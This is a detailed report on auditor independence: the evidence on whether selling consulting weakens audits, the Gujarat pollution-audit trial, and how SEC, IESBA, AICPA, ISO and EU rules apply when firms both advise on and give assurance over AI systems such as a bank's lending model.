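Auditors may be firmest on going-concern opinions, because if a company collapses months after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning. A generous estimate of unpaid bills is much harder for outsiders to detect, so an auditor could give way on such estimates while holding firm on going-concern opinions.

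Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, are more direct evidence of a bad audit. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared the fees that restating companies paid their auditors from 1995 to 2000 with those paid by similar companies that did not restate. The results depended on which service the fees were for.

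| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|
| Design of financial information systems | None that was significant | Banned |
| Internal audit | None that was significant | Banned |
| Tax services | Fewer restatements | Allowed with approval |
| Unspecified services | Some evidence of more restatements | Depends on the service |

The study therefore did not support two of the Act's bans. Tax work may help auditors understand a company, though better-run companies may also buy more of it. The result for unspecified services is harder to use, because a regulator cannot ban a category without knowing what is in it. That category could include advice on deals like those Andersen worked on for Enron.

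Restatements are also an imperfect measure, because they reveal only the errors that someone later found and corrected. An auditor who helped a client hide an error could make a restatement less likely. Palmrose, who co-wrote the study, held a professorship named after PricewaterhouseCoopers and co-wrote an article calling the SEC's 2000 independence rule a regulatory failure. Both facts are relevant to weighing the study, though neither invalidates its results.

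### What the reviews found

*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. It concludes that the research does not clearly show harm to actual audit quality, but investors and others tend to think worse of an audit when the auditor sells other services. Tax advice seemed less of a problem than other consulting.

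Studies of qualified opinions, in which an auditor objects to some part of the accounts, show how mixed the evidence is. Of the 14 that Quick and colleagues list, six found that auditors with higher non-audit fees qualified their opinions less often, and six found no significant effect. One found a weak effect in the opposite direction, and one found that the effect varied by service.

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* reached a slightly less favourable conclusion by statistically combining results from separate studies, which can reveal an effect too small for most single studies to detect. High non-audit fees were associated with more earnings management and fewer going-concern warnings. But the overall correlation between fees and poor reporting was only 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

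A correlation of 0.02 can reflect a serious effect on rare events. Suppose auditors miss a major error at 10 in every 1,000 companies that buy little advice, and at 15 in every 1,000 that buy a lot. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation between buying advice and a missed error is about 0.02, even though missed errors are 50% more common in the second group. The review's figure combines many measures and does not show that this is happening, but a low average correlation cannot rule out a few more audit failures like Enron.

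Results also vary by country. *A meta-analysis of the determinants of modified audit opinion decisions* found that auditors with higher non-audit fees objected to accounts less often, but the effect was significant only outside the United States. *Characteristics of auditors' non-audit services and accruals quality in Malaysia* examined 1,117 observations from 2009 to 2011 and found lower-quality accruals where auditors sold other services. The link held for both regular and one-off services, which counts against the theory that regular advice helps the auditor by building knowledge of the client.

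Studies that measure only fees already paid may miss part of the pressure on auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which auditors produced poorer audits for clients that seemed willing to buy other services in the future. In most fee studies, an auditor hoping for a first consulting contract would appear to have no conflict.

### Why the studies disagree

Companies choose how much advice to buy from their auditors, and those that buy a lot differ in other ways from those that buy little. A company taking over a rival may pay its auditor to examine the target's finances, and the takeover can also make the buyer's accounts unusual. A researcher who compares this company with one that made no takeover may attribute the effects of the deal to the advice. Statistical controls adjust only for differences that researchers can measure.

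The law also limits what researchers can study, because American data from after 2002 cannot show how the banned services would have affected audits. A finding of no harm may therefore mean that the ban worked. The fee figures are not fully comparable over time either. Companies disclosed their 2002 fees twice, first in three categories and a year later in four, and the Cato Institute notes that the definitions became less precise.

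Researchers also cannot observe audit quality directly, and *External Audit Quality* (2025) describes the concept itself as contested. The substitutes they use can mislead. An auditor who qualifies few opinions may be too lenient, or may have clients with good accounts. Quick and colleagues point out that advice could itself improve the accounts, if the consultants fix a problem before the audit begins. Weak measures also make any effect harder to find, so *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* warns that some findings of no harm may reflect poor measurement.

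Selling advice can make an auditor look less independent even when it does not weaken the audit. Raghunandan, who co-wrote the going-concern study, also studied shareholders' votes in 2003 on whether to approve their company's auditor. He concluded that perceptions of non-audit fees can influence the vote, according to FIU BizNews. Investors may be overreacting, or they may be noticing something that the usual measures miss, but in either case an assurance report is less useful if its readers distrust it.

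Friedman and Mahieux's model does not resolve the disagreement. In it, a ban on selling advice to audit clients could raise or lower audit quality. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the model assumes that companies want auditors to examine their books closely. It therefore covers competition and prices but not the pressure to please managers. In the model, auditors who cannot sell consulting to anyone compete for audits much as they would with no restrictions, so the predicted distortion comes from banning consulting for audit clients alone.

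### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Quick and colleagues describe an economic theory of how auditors come to depend on clients even without selling them advice. In this theory, audit firms charge less than their costs in the first year because they expect to recover the money later, and the client can threaten to leave before they have recovered it. A randomised trial is a much better test of this kind of pressure than fee comparisons, because auditors are exposed to it at random.

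*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a trial, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report.

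Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for their 2009 and 2010 audits.

| | Existing system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
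| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent staff repeated 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also carried out repeat measurements, called backchecks, at some plants under the existing system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the backchecks put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

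Across all pollutants, auditors under the existing system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer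 than 10% where they were only slightly over it.

The trial changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign the bonus separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and backchecks would achieve less if plants could still hire the most lenient firm.

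The trial also did not test the sale of advice. Auditors under both systems advised plants on controlling pollution, but as part of the audit rather than as a separate business, so the trial could not show how an auditor would behave if it hoped to win a large consulting contract from the plant. False reports fell by four-fifths even though the advice continued, which supports the view that how auditors are paid and appointed matters a great deal.

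The improvement was large partly because the audits were so bad at the start. Financial auditors in the United States face inspections, lawsuits and public scrutiny that Gujarat's pollution auditors did not, so the same reforms would probably improve their audits less. Duflo and colleagues add that the benefits might fade after two years if auditors and backcheckers began to collude. They suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year, because learning a company's books takes time.

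Studies of other industries support the trial's finding. Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose their inspectors favour lenient ones, and that emissions stations lose customers when they fail cars. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

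### Deliberate and unconscious bias

A Gujarat auditor who reported a reading without taking a measurement knew the number was false. Moore and colleagues' moral seduction theory concerns biased auditors who believe they are being fair. Fee studies cannot distinguish deliberate from unconscious bias, because the resulting audits look the same.

Laboratory experiments can come closer to establishing cause. Researchers give people the same ambiguous accounts and vary only whose auditor they play. In experiments of this kind by Max Bazerman, Don Moore and others, people playing the company's auditor tended to judge its accounts more favourably, even when asked for their honest private view. Because only the role differed, it must have caused the difference. But participants have no career, licence or long client relationship at stake, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real audit.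 Quick and colleagues found only a few experiments on how selling other services affects actual audit quality.

Duflo and colleagues saw their trial as a test of whether auditors' close ties to clients could withstand a change in incentives, and found that the change eliminated much of the false reporting. This is encouraging for reformers, but the trial mostly concerned measurements with a right answer. Backchecks and bonuses are harder to apply to judgments on which honest experts may differ, and those are the judgments most open to unconscious bias.

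Familiarity with a client may weaken an audit even when the auditor sells no advice. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence on changing the partner in charge of a financial audit is weaker. One study found few benefits overall, although companies issued more restatements in the first two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old errors.

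### What carries over to AI assurance

The reassuring results on consulting fees come from financial auditing, which is unusually well policed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam thought that lawsuits and reputation kept auditors honest, and both depend on somebody discovering a bad audit. When a company runs out of money, investors can see whether its auditor warned them, and when a company restates its accounts, the public learns that an auditor approved accounts containing an error. If a bad AI assurance report is unlikely to be discovered, a firm has less to lose by pleasing the client.

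AI assurance has no real equivalent of a restatement. Accounting rules define what counts as an error, and a listed company that finds a serious one has to correct its published figures. If a bank discovers that its lending model treats some applicants unfairly, it can retrain the model without telling the people who relied on an earlier assurance report. Even a public failure would not prove that the practitioner had done poor work, because the bank might have changed the model since the tests, or the criteria might never have covered the fault.

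Some mistakes would also not show up in the bank's records. The bank learns which borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a practitioner wrongly approved a model that rejected good customers, the mistake could go undetected for years.

Public reports of harm could fill part of this gap. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting incidents involving algorithms, similar to those for medicines and aircraft. Such reports can be informative; complaints about American nursing homes, for example, predicted the homes' next inspection results. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad street conditions, and someone refused a loan may not know that an algorithm made the decision. An incident database would also need to record who had assured each system before anyone could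 use it to judge the quality of assurance.

Outside researchers sometimes expose what official tests have missed. The US government's standards institute tested facial recognition systems regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring these differences only after an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to them. The institute then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The earlier tests were incomplete, but their results were not necessarily wrong. A later discovery about an AI system is therefore harder to interpret than a restatement of a company's accounts.

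Gujarat's backchecks may be a better model because they do not depend on harm occurring first. A regulator could have a second practitioner repeat a random fifth of the tests on the lending model, using the same data and a saved copy of the same version. This would be easier in one respect than rechecking a factory, whose emissions change from day to day. The checks should be unannounced, because patients in a study of 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. Repeat tests would expose careless or dishonest work, but not a fault that neither practitioner's criteria covered.

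Repeat tests could also provide the missing evidence on advice. Researchers could compare how often practitioners make errors that favour the client when their firms have advised it and when they have not. This would measure bias far better than accruals do. Researchers would also need to know how much each client had paid for advice. The fee disclosures used in research on financial audits cover only what a listed company pays its own auditor, so they would miss a bank that bought both AI advice and AI assurance from a firm that does not audit its accounts.

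## What independence rules allow when the work concerns AI

Whether a firm can legally design a bank's AI system and later vouch for it depends mostly on whether the firm also audits the bank's accounts, because the strictest independence rules protect readers of financial statements. Accountants who report on AI to other readers have much more freedom to judge their own conflicts of interest.

Three sets of rules matter most. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, usually called Rule 2-01, covers firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Accounting bodies in many countries base their codes on one written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). Part 4A covers audits and reviews of accounts, and Part 4B covers other assurance, including reports on AI. IESBA's *Alignment of Part 4B of the Code to ISAE 3000 (Revised)* matched Part 4B's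 terms to the general standard for that kind of assurance. The AICPA has its own code for American accountants, which also applies when the client is not listed.

The table applies these rules to the bank with the lending model, assuming that it is listed in New York.

| Engagement | SEC rule | International code | AICPA code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor designs an AI model that feeds the accounts | Banned | Banned | Banned |
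| The auditor gives assurance over AI controls | Allowed if the audit committee approves first | Allowed | Allowed |
| A firm that does not audit the bank designs its AI governance, then gives assurance over it a year later | Normally does not apply | The firm judges the threat | Allowed if management kept responsibility and the firm judges the threat acceptable |
| One firm advises and another gives assurance, and neither audits the bank | Normally does not apply | Allowed | Allowed |

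### When the auditor builds the model

Suppose the lending model also estimates each borrower's chance of default, and the bank uses those estimates to calculate how much to set aside for bad loans, an amount that appears in its accounts. The SEC bans an auditor from designing or implementing a system that generates information significant to a client's financial statements, so the bank's auditor cannot build this model. Neither can the auditor's sister firms abroad, because the SEC counts an auditor's associated entities worldwide as part of the same firm.

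An exception applies if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not test the system's results. A model that chooses which customers receive a marketing email would probably qualify. A model that only accepts or rejects loan applications is harder to classify. It does not determine any figure in the accounts, but an auditor might test its records to confirm that the loans are genuine.

Even when the exception applies, the firm must meet the SEC's general standard. This requires that a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the firm could judge the client impartially. The SEC looks first at whether the service gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, or requires the auditor to check its own work, take a management role or advocate for the client. It encourages firms to consult its chief accountant's office about services that the rule does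 not describe.

The SEC also bans auditors from operating a client's information system, with the same exception. Its ban on performing any "ongoing monitoring function" for a client has no such exception. The Big Four therefore cannot sell many of their new managed services to the companies they audit. Cobey thinks accountants should monitor AI agents in real time, but the monitoring ban appears to prevent auditors from doing this for the companies they audit, even if the agents only answer customers' questions.

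The bans apply from the start of the period under audit. If a firm finished building the bank's model in November 2026 and became its auditor for 2027, the specific ban on designing systems would not apply. But the firm would still be auditing a bad-loan figure that came from its own model, so the firm and the bank's audit committee would have to decide whether the firm met the general independence standard.

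The international code leads to the same result for a listed bank. IFAC, the global federation of accounting bodies, describes a general ban on services to such audit clients that "might create a self-review threat". The word "might" makes the ban broad, because a firm cannot avoid it by arguing that the threat is small. IESBA (2023) clarified how the code applies to technology services, effective for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024. For a small private company, the code sometimes allows a firm to do the work with safeguards, such as having separate teams build the system and audit the accounts. The AICPA's code is stricter and bars a firm from designing a financial information system for any company it audits.

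### When the auditor tests the controls

Assurance is not on the SEC's list of prohibited services, so a bank's auditor can test whether a risk officer signed off on every version of a lending model. The audit committee must approve the engagement first, even for a small AI report, because the exemption for small jobs does not cover formal assurance.

The SEC's rule on pay gives audit partners a reason to sell assurance rather than advice. Firms may not reward an audit partner for selling other services to a company whose audit the partner works on, but the ban excludes "audit, review or attest services" (attest services are formal assurance). A partner who works on a bank's audit could therefore earn a bonus for selling the bank an assurance report on its AI controls, but not for selling it a workshop on AI strategy. Some of the firms' offers mix advice with assurance, so how a firm labels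 an engagement could affect what it may pay the partner who sold it.

The auditor also has to avoid designing controls, for example by drafting a replacement for a sign-off control that failed. A practitioner who tests a sample of the model's decisions each month to support a conclusion is doing assurance, but if managers use those tests as their own check on the model, the practitioner may be doing the monitoring that the SEC bans.

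Britain's list of permitted services is narrower. It allows an auditor to give extra assurance on a listed client's operational controls if the work is closely linked to the audit. That could include controls over a model that helps calculate bad loans, but probably not those over a chatbot.

The bank's auditor faces stricter limits on advising the bank than any other accounting firm does. In theory, that makes it the most independent firm the bank could choose for AI assurance, though it also has a financial interest in keeping its audit fee.

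### When the adviser returns to give assurance

Suppose a firm finished designing a bank's AI governance on 31 March 2026. The firm does not audit the bank. The bank then asks the firm for assurance over that governance for the year to 31 March 2027, so that it can show the assurance report to a buyer of its loans.

The SEC's independence rule would not normally apply. Its definition of an audit client is broad enough to include a company whose "other information" an accountant attests to, but the rule covers only engagements for which the securities laws require independence, and the bank would be giving this report privately to a buyer.

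Part 4B of the international code applies, but it leaves the main decision to the firm. The firm must be independent during the engagement and the period that the report covers. The advice ended before that period began, so the dates alone do not disqualify the firm. The firm must still consider whether its earlier work creates a threat. The code's examples of self-review threats include designing IT controls and then reporting on them. If the threat is too great, the firm must decline the work or reduce the threat to an acceptable level, for example by using staff who took no part in the advice or having an uninvolved colleague review the conclusion.

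Part 4B forbids a firm to take on management's responsibilities for the matter it reports on. If the firm had decided which model versions the bank could use, it could not then give assurance over those decisions, but if it had only recommended the sign-off rule and the bank's managers had adopted it, the firm could accept the engagement after judging the threat to its independence acceptable.

The severity of the threat depends on what the firm concludes about the control. Reporting only whether the risk officer signed each version takes little judgment, since the signatures are either there or missing. If the firm also reports on whether a single sign-off is enough to catch a faulty model, it is judging its own recommendation. Omitting that question would reduce the threat, but the buyer would then have no independent opinion on the design.

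For public-interest clients, the code recognises that people expect more independence when a report will be public or go to a regulator. In those cases, it encourages but does not require the firm to disclose a self-review threat.

The AICPA's code has a similar effect. Before a firm advises an assurance client, the client must agree to make the management decisions, appoint a suitably skilled employee to oversee the work and accept responsibility for the results. In assurance work other than financial audits, advice on unrelated subjects generally does not impair independence. The firm in the earlier example that earns £3m a year advising the bank on branch closures could still test the bank's lending model.

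These codes are therefore weaker than the self-review ban that critics treat as the mildest form of separation. They require a firm to consider whether it can judge its own work fairly, but the firm stands to lose a fee if it decides it can't. A firm may have stricter internal policies, and a professional body could discipline it for an unreasonable decision, but no outsider has to approve the engagement in advance.

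IESBA has gone further in sustainability assurance, another new market. Its standards set the same independence requirements as for financial audits on the engagements they cover (IESBA, 2025). They are written for every kind of provider, including certifiers that are not accountants. AI assurance has no equivalent standards. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* argues that the existing code can keep pace with AI without constant revision, and says practical guidance is coming. General principles adapt well to new technology, but relying on them would still leave the firm to decide whether to judge its own work.

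According to ICAS's *IESBA revises Code of Ethics to respond to transformative effects of technology*, the 2023 revisions also recognize that accountants may face a self-interest threat if they lack both the expertise to use and explain a technology and access to an expert. They might accept the developer's account of a model to avoid admitting that they lack the expertise.

If one firm designs the governance and another gives assurance over it, the self-review threat disappears, but the assurance firm must still check its other ties to the bank. IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) lists sections of Part 4B on fees, gifts, loans, business relationships, family ties, recent employment and long association with a client. For example, a practitioner who worked in the bank's data science team last year could be judging a model they helped to build.

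### Certifiers, notified bodies and strategy consultancies

The rule is clearer for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for certifiers of management systems, forbids them to offer consultancy on such systems, even to companies they do not certify. Consultancy includes writing a company's procedures or giving it specific advice on setting up its system. A certifier can still run general training courses, as long as the trainers don't offer solutions tailored to one company.

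Under this standard, the firm that designed the bank's AI governance could not be a certifier at all. A related company could be, but the relationship would create a significant threat to impartiality. A two-year wait is a recognised way to address that threat, so if the advice ended on 31 March 2026, the related company could certify the system from April 2028. An individual consultant must also wait two years before joining the certification team. Part 4B sets no fixed waiting period for accountants.

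Certifiers also may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper if a company hired a particular consultancy. Deloitte's promotion of combined "advisory and assurance services" would be hard to reconcile with that rule if Deloitte were the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, builds on these requirements for certifiers that assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and adds requirements on their knowledge of AI.

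This separation has limits. The ban on consultancy applies to the certifier and the entities it controls, so a large network can put its certification work in a separate company, as EY does with EY CertifyPoint in the Netherlands. The client still chooses and pays the certifier. Accreditation, in which a national body checks that a certifier follows the standard, is often voluntary, so a buyer needs to confirm that a certificate came from an accredited certifier.

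The European Union's AI Act sets strict independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to check certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independence, particularly consultancy.

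However, the Act would not require a notified body to check the bank's lending model. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but lets providers check their own. Notified bodies mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The strict rule therefore does not cover many of the systems consultancies advise on.

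Strategy consultancies have no comparable independence rules. McKinsey could design the bank's AI governance, review it a year later and give the bank a favourable report. Its contract might limit this, but no professional code would require McKinsey to assess the self-review threat. A few laws on online platforms and hiring tools do set independence conditions for anyone who audits those platforms or tools.

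### Partnerships with AI developers

Independence rules deal mainly with a firm's ties to its client, but the large firms also have commercial ties to the companies whose AI their clients use. The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that KPMG will embed Anthropic's Claude in a platform for most of its non-audit services. Deloitte and PwC have agreements with Anthropic that include developing products for particular industries. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and KPMG has alliances with both Microsoft and Google.

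These partnerships create a conflict when a firm also audits the AI developer. An auditor may not have any direct business relationship with a company it audits, or an indirect one that is material. It may still provide professional services to the company and buy its products as an ordinary consumer. A firm that audited Anthropic could therefore buy Claude for its staff, but could not develop and market a product with Anthropic.

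As accounting firms form more partnerships with AI developers, those developers have fewer auditors to choose from. Francine McKenna, who writes The Dig and once worked on independence compliance at PwC, infers that EY probably audits Anthropic because the other three Big Four firms have announced partnerships with it. Her inference is plausible, but it assumes that the firms are obeying the rules and have disclosed every relevant deal.

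A firm could also end a partnership to win an audit. When a company first files to sell shares to the public, the SEC applies its independence rules from the start of the last completed financial year before the filing, provided that the auditor met other applicable standards before then. If an AI developer with a calendar financial year filed in June 2027, the SEC's rules would apply from 1 January 2026, so a partnership that ended in December 2025 would not break them. The AICPA's code would apply to earlier years, but it bars only material joint business arrangements with audit clients.

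Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has described a harder case, in which an audit firm's business partner is not an audit client but relies on a company that is. For instance, the firm might sell an AI product with a start-up that runs it on an audit client's cloud service. Each sale would then bring the client some revenue, and the firm would have to decide whether this was a material indirect relationship. In an interview quoted in McKenna's newsletter article *Auditor Independence*, Hohl said he wanted to see how common such arrangements were and how firms monitored them.

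A different conflict arises if the bank builds its lending model on Claude and hires KPMG to give assurance over it. A finding that Claude made the model unreliable could damage a product on which KPMG's own services depend. The SEC's restrictions on business relationships and the equivalent section of Part 4B would not cover this conflict, because they concern a firm's relationships with its client, and Anthropic is the bank's supplier. The code's general principles would still require KPMG to consider whether its partnership with Anthropic threatened its objectivity, but KPMG would make that judgement itself.

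### EY and PeopleSoft

The main precedent for these partnerships is EY's relationship with PeopleSoft, a business software company it audited from 1994 to 1999. EY earned almost $1.7m from those audits and, over roughly the same period, about $425m from installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies. Brenda Murray, the SEC's chief administrative law judge, ruled in 2004 that EY had not been independent (*In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP*).

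The ruling concerned two relationships. The smaller involved a joint product, a version of EY's software for managing employees abroad that EY built with PeopleSoft's programming tools. EY agreed to pay PeopleSoft 15% of each licence fee and at least $300,000 in royalties. It licensed only three copies and earned $767,500. EY argued that it was an ordinary consumer of PeopleSoft's tools, but Murray disagreed because EY had put them into a new product and sold it.

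The larger relationship was EY's business installing PeopleSoft's software. Murray accepted that EY's consultants needed an agreement with PeopleSoft to do this work, and that the agreement alone did not break the rules. EY broke them by going "too far" in selling alongside PeopleSoft. The two companies shared confidential information about customers, worked together to win particular contracts and described each other as partners. EY noted that customers signed separate contracts with each company, but Murray found that this did not make the companies' shared interest in sales acceptable.

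EY's safeguards had failed. Some of its consultants had a list of forbidden activities, including joint marketing and using the word "alliance", but EY never formally adopted the list and did much of what it prohibited. EY's senior independence expert, a former SEC chief accountant, approved the software agreement after two or three phone calls without reading it. The partner in charge of the audit did not learn of the agreement for more than four years. These failures are a reason not to leave such decisions largely to a firm's own judgement.

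Murray barred EY from taking on new SEC audit clients for six months, ordered it to hire an outside consultant and made it give up $1.686m in audit fees, plus interest, according to Accounting Today's *Judge Bars E&Y from Accepting New SEC Audit Clients for Six Months* (2004). EY called the penalties harsh but did not appeal, according to Carlino's *E&Y won't challenge client ban*. The money was about 0.4% of what EY had earned from installing the software, so the suspension was probably the greater deterrent.

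Under the ruling, it was enough that a reasonable investor who knew the facts would have doubted EY's objectivity, whether or not PeopleSoft's accounts contained errors. A firm that audited an AI developer could therefore break the rules by selling jointly with it, even if the audit was sound. The firm could probably still install the developer's models for other companies if it sold its services separately from the developer.

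The precedent does not apply to KPMG's hypothetical report on the bank's model, because KPMG would not be auditing its own business partner, as EY was. A regulator could extend the reasoning by asking whether the buyer of the bank's loans would trust the report after learning of KPMG's deal with Anthropic. No rule now requires KPMG to tell the buyer about the deal.

### Britain's guidance on AI insights

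An auditor's software, including AI tools, may reveal something useful about a client's business, and passing it on could amount to free consulting. Britain's FRC published guidance on this, *Ethics and Technology*, on 16 November 2026. It covers auditors who share such insights with managers or directors, and auditors who let the client use the software to generate insights itself.

Auditors had asked for help in applying the FRC's ethical standard to particular situations, according to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*. The guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones. It identifies four threats, which Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, summarises. They could affect the bank's auditor as follows:

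- **Management:** the auditor's software ranks the bank's branches, and managers rely on the ranking to decide which to close, so the auditor is in effect helping to run the bank.
- **Self-review:** the bank redesigns a control on the basis of the auditor's insight, and the auditor tests that control the next year.
- **Self-interest:** the auditor shows the bank impressive software that it doesn't have, in the hope of selling it more work.
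- **Familiarity:** the auditor regularly offers tips on subjects unrelated to the audit and becomes too close to management.

The FRC considers the risk greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit. If the auditor finds a weakness in the lending model's controls while checking the bad-loan figure, it can usually report that without a formal review of its independence. Auditing standards require auditors to tell directors about significant weaknesses in controls, and the FRC does not treat those reports as a separate service. The auditor would need to think much more carefully about its independence before analysing customer complaints to suggest a new mortgage product.

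The self-interest threat applies most directly to the firms' marketing. The FRC warned that auditors who share insights from their own or emerging technology may appear to be using it as a "basis for winning future work". *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) described this as a warning not to overhype AI to sell clients additional services. A firm might hope to sell more to a listed client after giving up its audit, or to win other work that the rules allow.

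The guidance applies only to companies that a firm audits. A firm that provides AI assurance to a bank it does not audit could use the same software to win consulting work from that bank, and would have to rely on the general code.

### The American reviews

The SEC is reviewing its independence rules in three steps, which Hohl outlined in a Center for Audit Quality webinar in July 2026. Its staff will first update the answers to common questions in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, some of which date from 2019. The SEC will then work with the PCAOB to align the two bodies' rules. Finally, the SEC may revise its own rules, but it won't propose changes before 2027.

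The PCAOB adopted the AICPA's independence standards on an interim basis when it was set up more than two decades ago. Hohl said in May 2026 that the board could revise or rescind rules that conflict with newer SEC requirements. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). He also suggested that the SEC might later consider how companies' use of AI agents in financial reporting affects auditor independence.

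McKenna sees this as deregulation. She points out that Hohl said in December 2025 that "nothing" was in the works to loosen the rules, but five months later supported rescinding the PCAOB's rules. She believes the aim is to let the largest firms keep their partnerships with AI developers and sell more tax services to audit clients. Hohl is a retired EY partner, as are the PCAOB's chairman and the head of the board that sets American accounting standards. Their shared background is a reason for scrutiny, but it does not show what they intend.

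At a University of Southern California conference in June, Hohl denied that the SEC was trying to weaken its standards, saying, "Nothing could be further from the truth." According to Ho, he also said the SEC wanted clear rules suited to current business. He had recently heard from two directors of a company who said independence restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. For large multinational companies, only the biggest firms are realistic auditors, and a consulting contract or partnership with one of them may rule that firm out. Looser rules would give these companies more choice, but firms could also do so by giving up some of their partnerships.

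Hohl's denial will be easier to assess once the SEC or PCAOB proposes specific changes. Whatever the intention, repealing a PCAOB rule will loosen the limits on auditors only if that rule is stricter than the SEC's. McKenna fears, for example, that repeal could allow auditors to sell tax advice to audit clients for fees that depend on the result. The SEC's rule generally bans such fees but exempts some tax fees that depend on the findings of courts or government agencies, so her concern is stronger for those cases than for tax advice as a whole.

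The SEC's review is unlikely to change much for a firm that designs a bank's AI governance and later gives assurance over it, because the SEC's rules normally apply only if the firm also audits the bank. The AICPA could do more, since its code covers such work by American accountants. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the AICPA is considering how technology and private equity affect independence. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member who now works at Oath Verified, wants the AICPA to hear more from technology companies. These companies could help the AICPA understand how AI systems work, but some are also business partners of the firms its code governs.

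## What an AI assurance report can establish

Independence rules determine who may sign an assurance report on AI. How far a reader can rely on the report also depends on what the practitioner tested. The firms' formal assurance mostly covers the controls around an AI system, and covers less of what the system produces. The European Union and New York City already require some outside audits of algorithms, so readers can compare what the firms offer with a public record.

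### From scope to conclusion

Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot that answers questions about fees. A supermarket chain wants to offer the chatbot on its website to shoppers who hold its store card, but first asks the bank for assurance. The bank hires a firm to report under ISAE 3000 or its American counterpart, the AICPA's attestation standards.

The bank and the firm begin by agreeing the scope and criteria in writing. The scope might be the English version of the chatbot during 2026. The bank might propose three criteria:

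- staff review 20 answers every week and correct any errors they find;
- the bank puts 200 test questions to each new version before releasing it;
- no more than 1% of answers misstate a fee.

The first two criteria concern controls, and the third concerns what customers are told. The firm must decline the work if the criteria are unsuitable or if it cannot get the evidence, but it cannot make the bank include the third criterion.

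Management usually makes its own claims before the practitioner tests them. For example, Google (2025) published an audit report on its Google Play app store under an EU law. In it, Google's managers first state whether the store complied with each legal obligation, and the accountants' assurance report follows.

The practitioner then considers whether each control is well designed, meaning that it would catch errors if staff carried it out as described. The practitioner reads the procedure, interviews the reviewers and traces an answer from the chatbot's log to its correction. If the reviewers look only at answers that customers have complained about, the design is poor, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

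A well-designed control may still fail in practice, so the practitioner next tests whether it operated. For the weekly review, the practitioner chooses some weeks and inspects the records, but samples can mislead here too. If staff skipped 10 of the year's 52 reviews and the practitioner checks eight weeks at random, the chance of finding no skipped weeks is about 16%.

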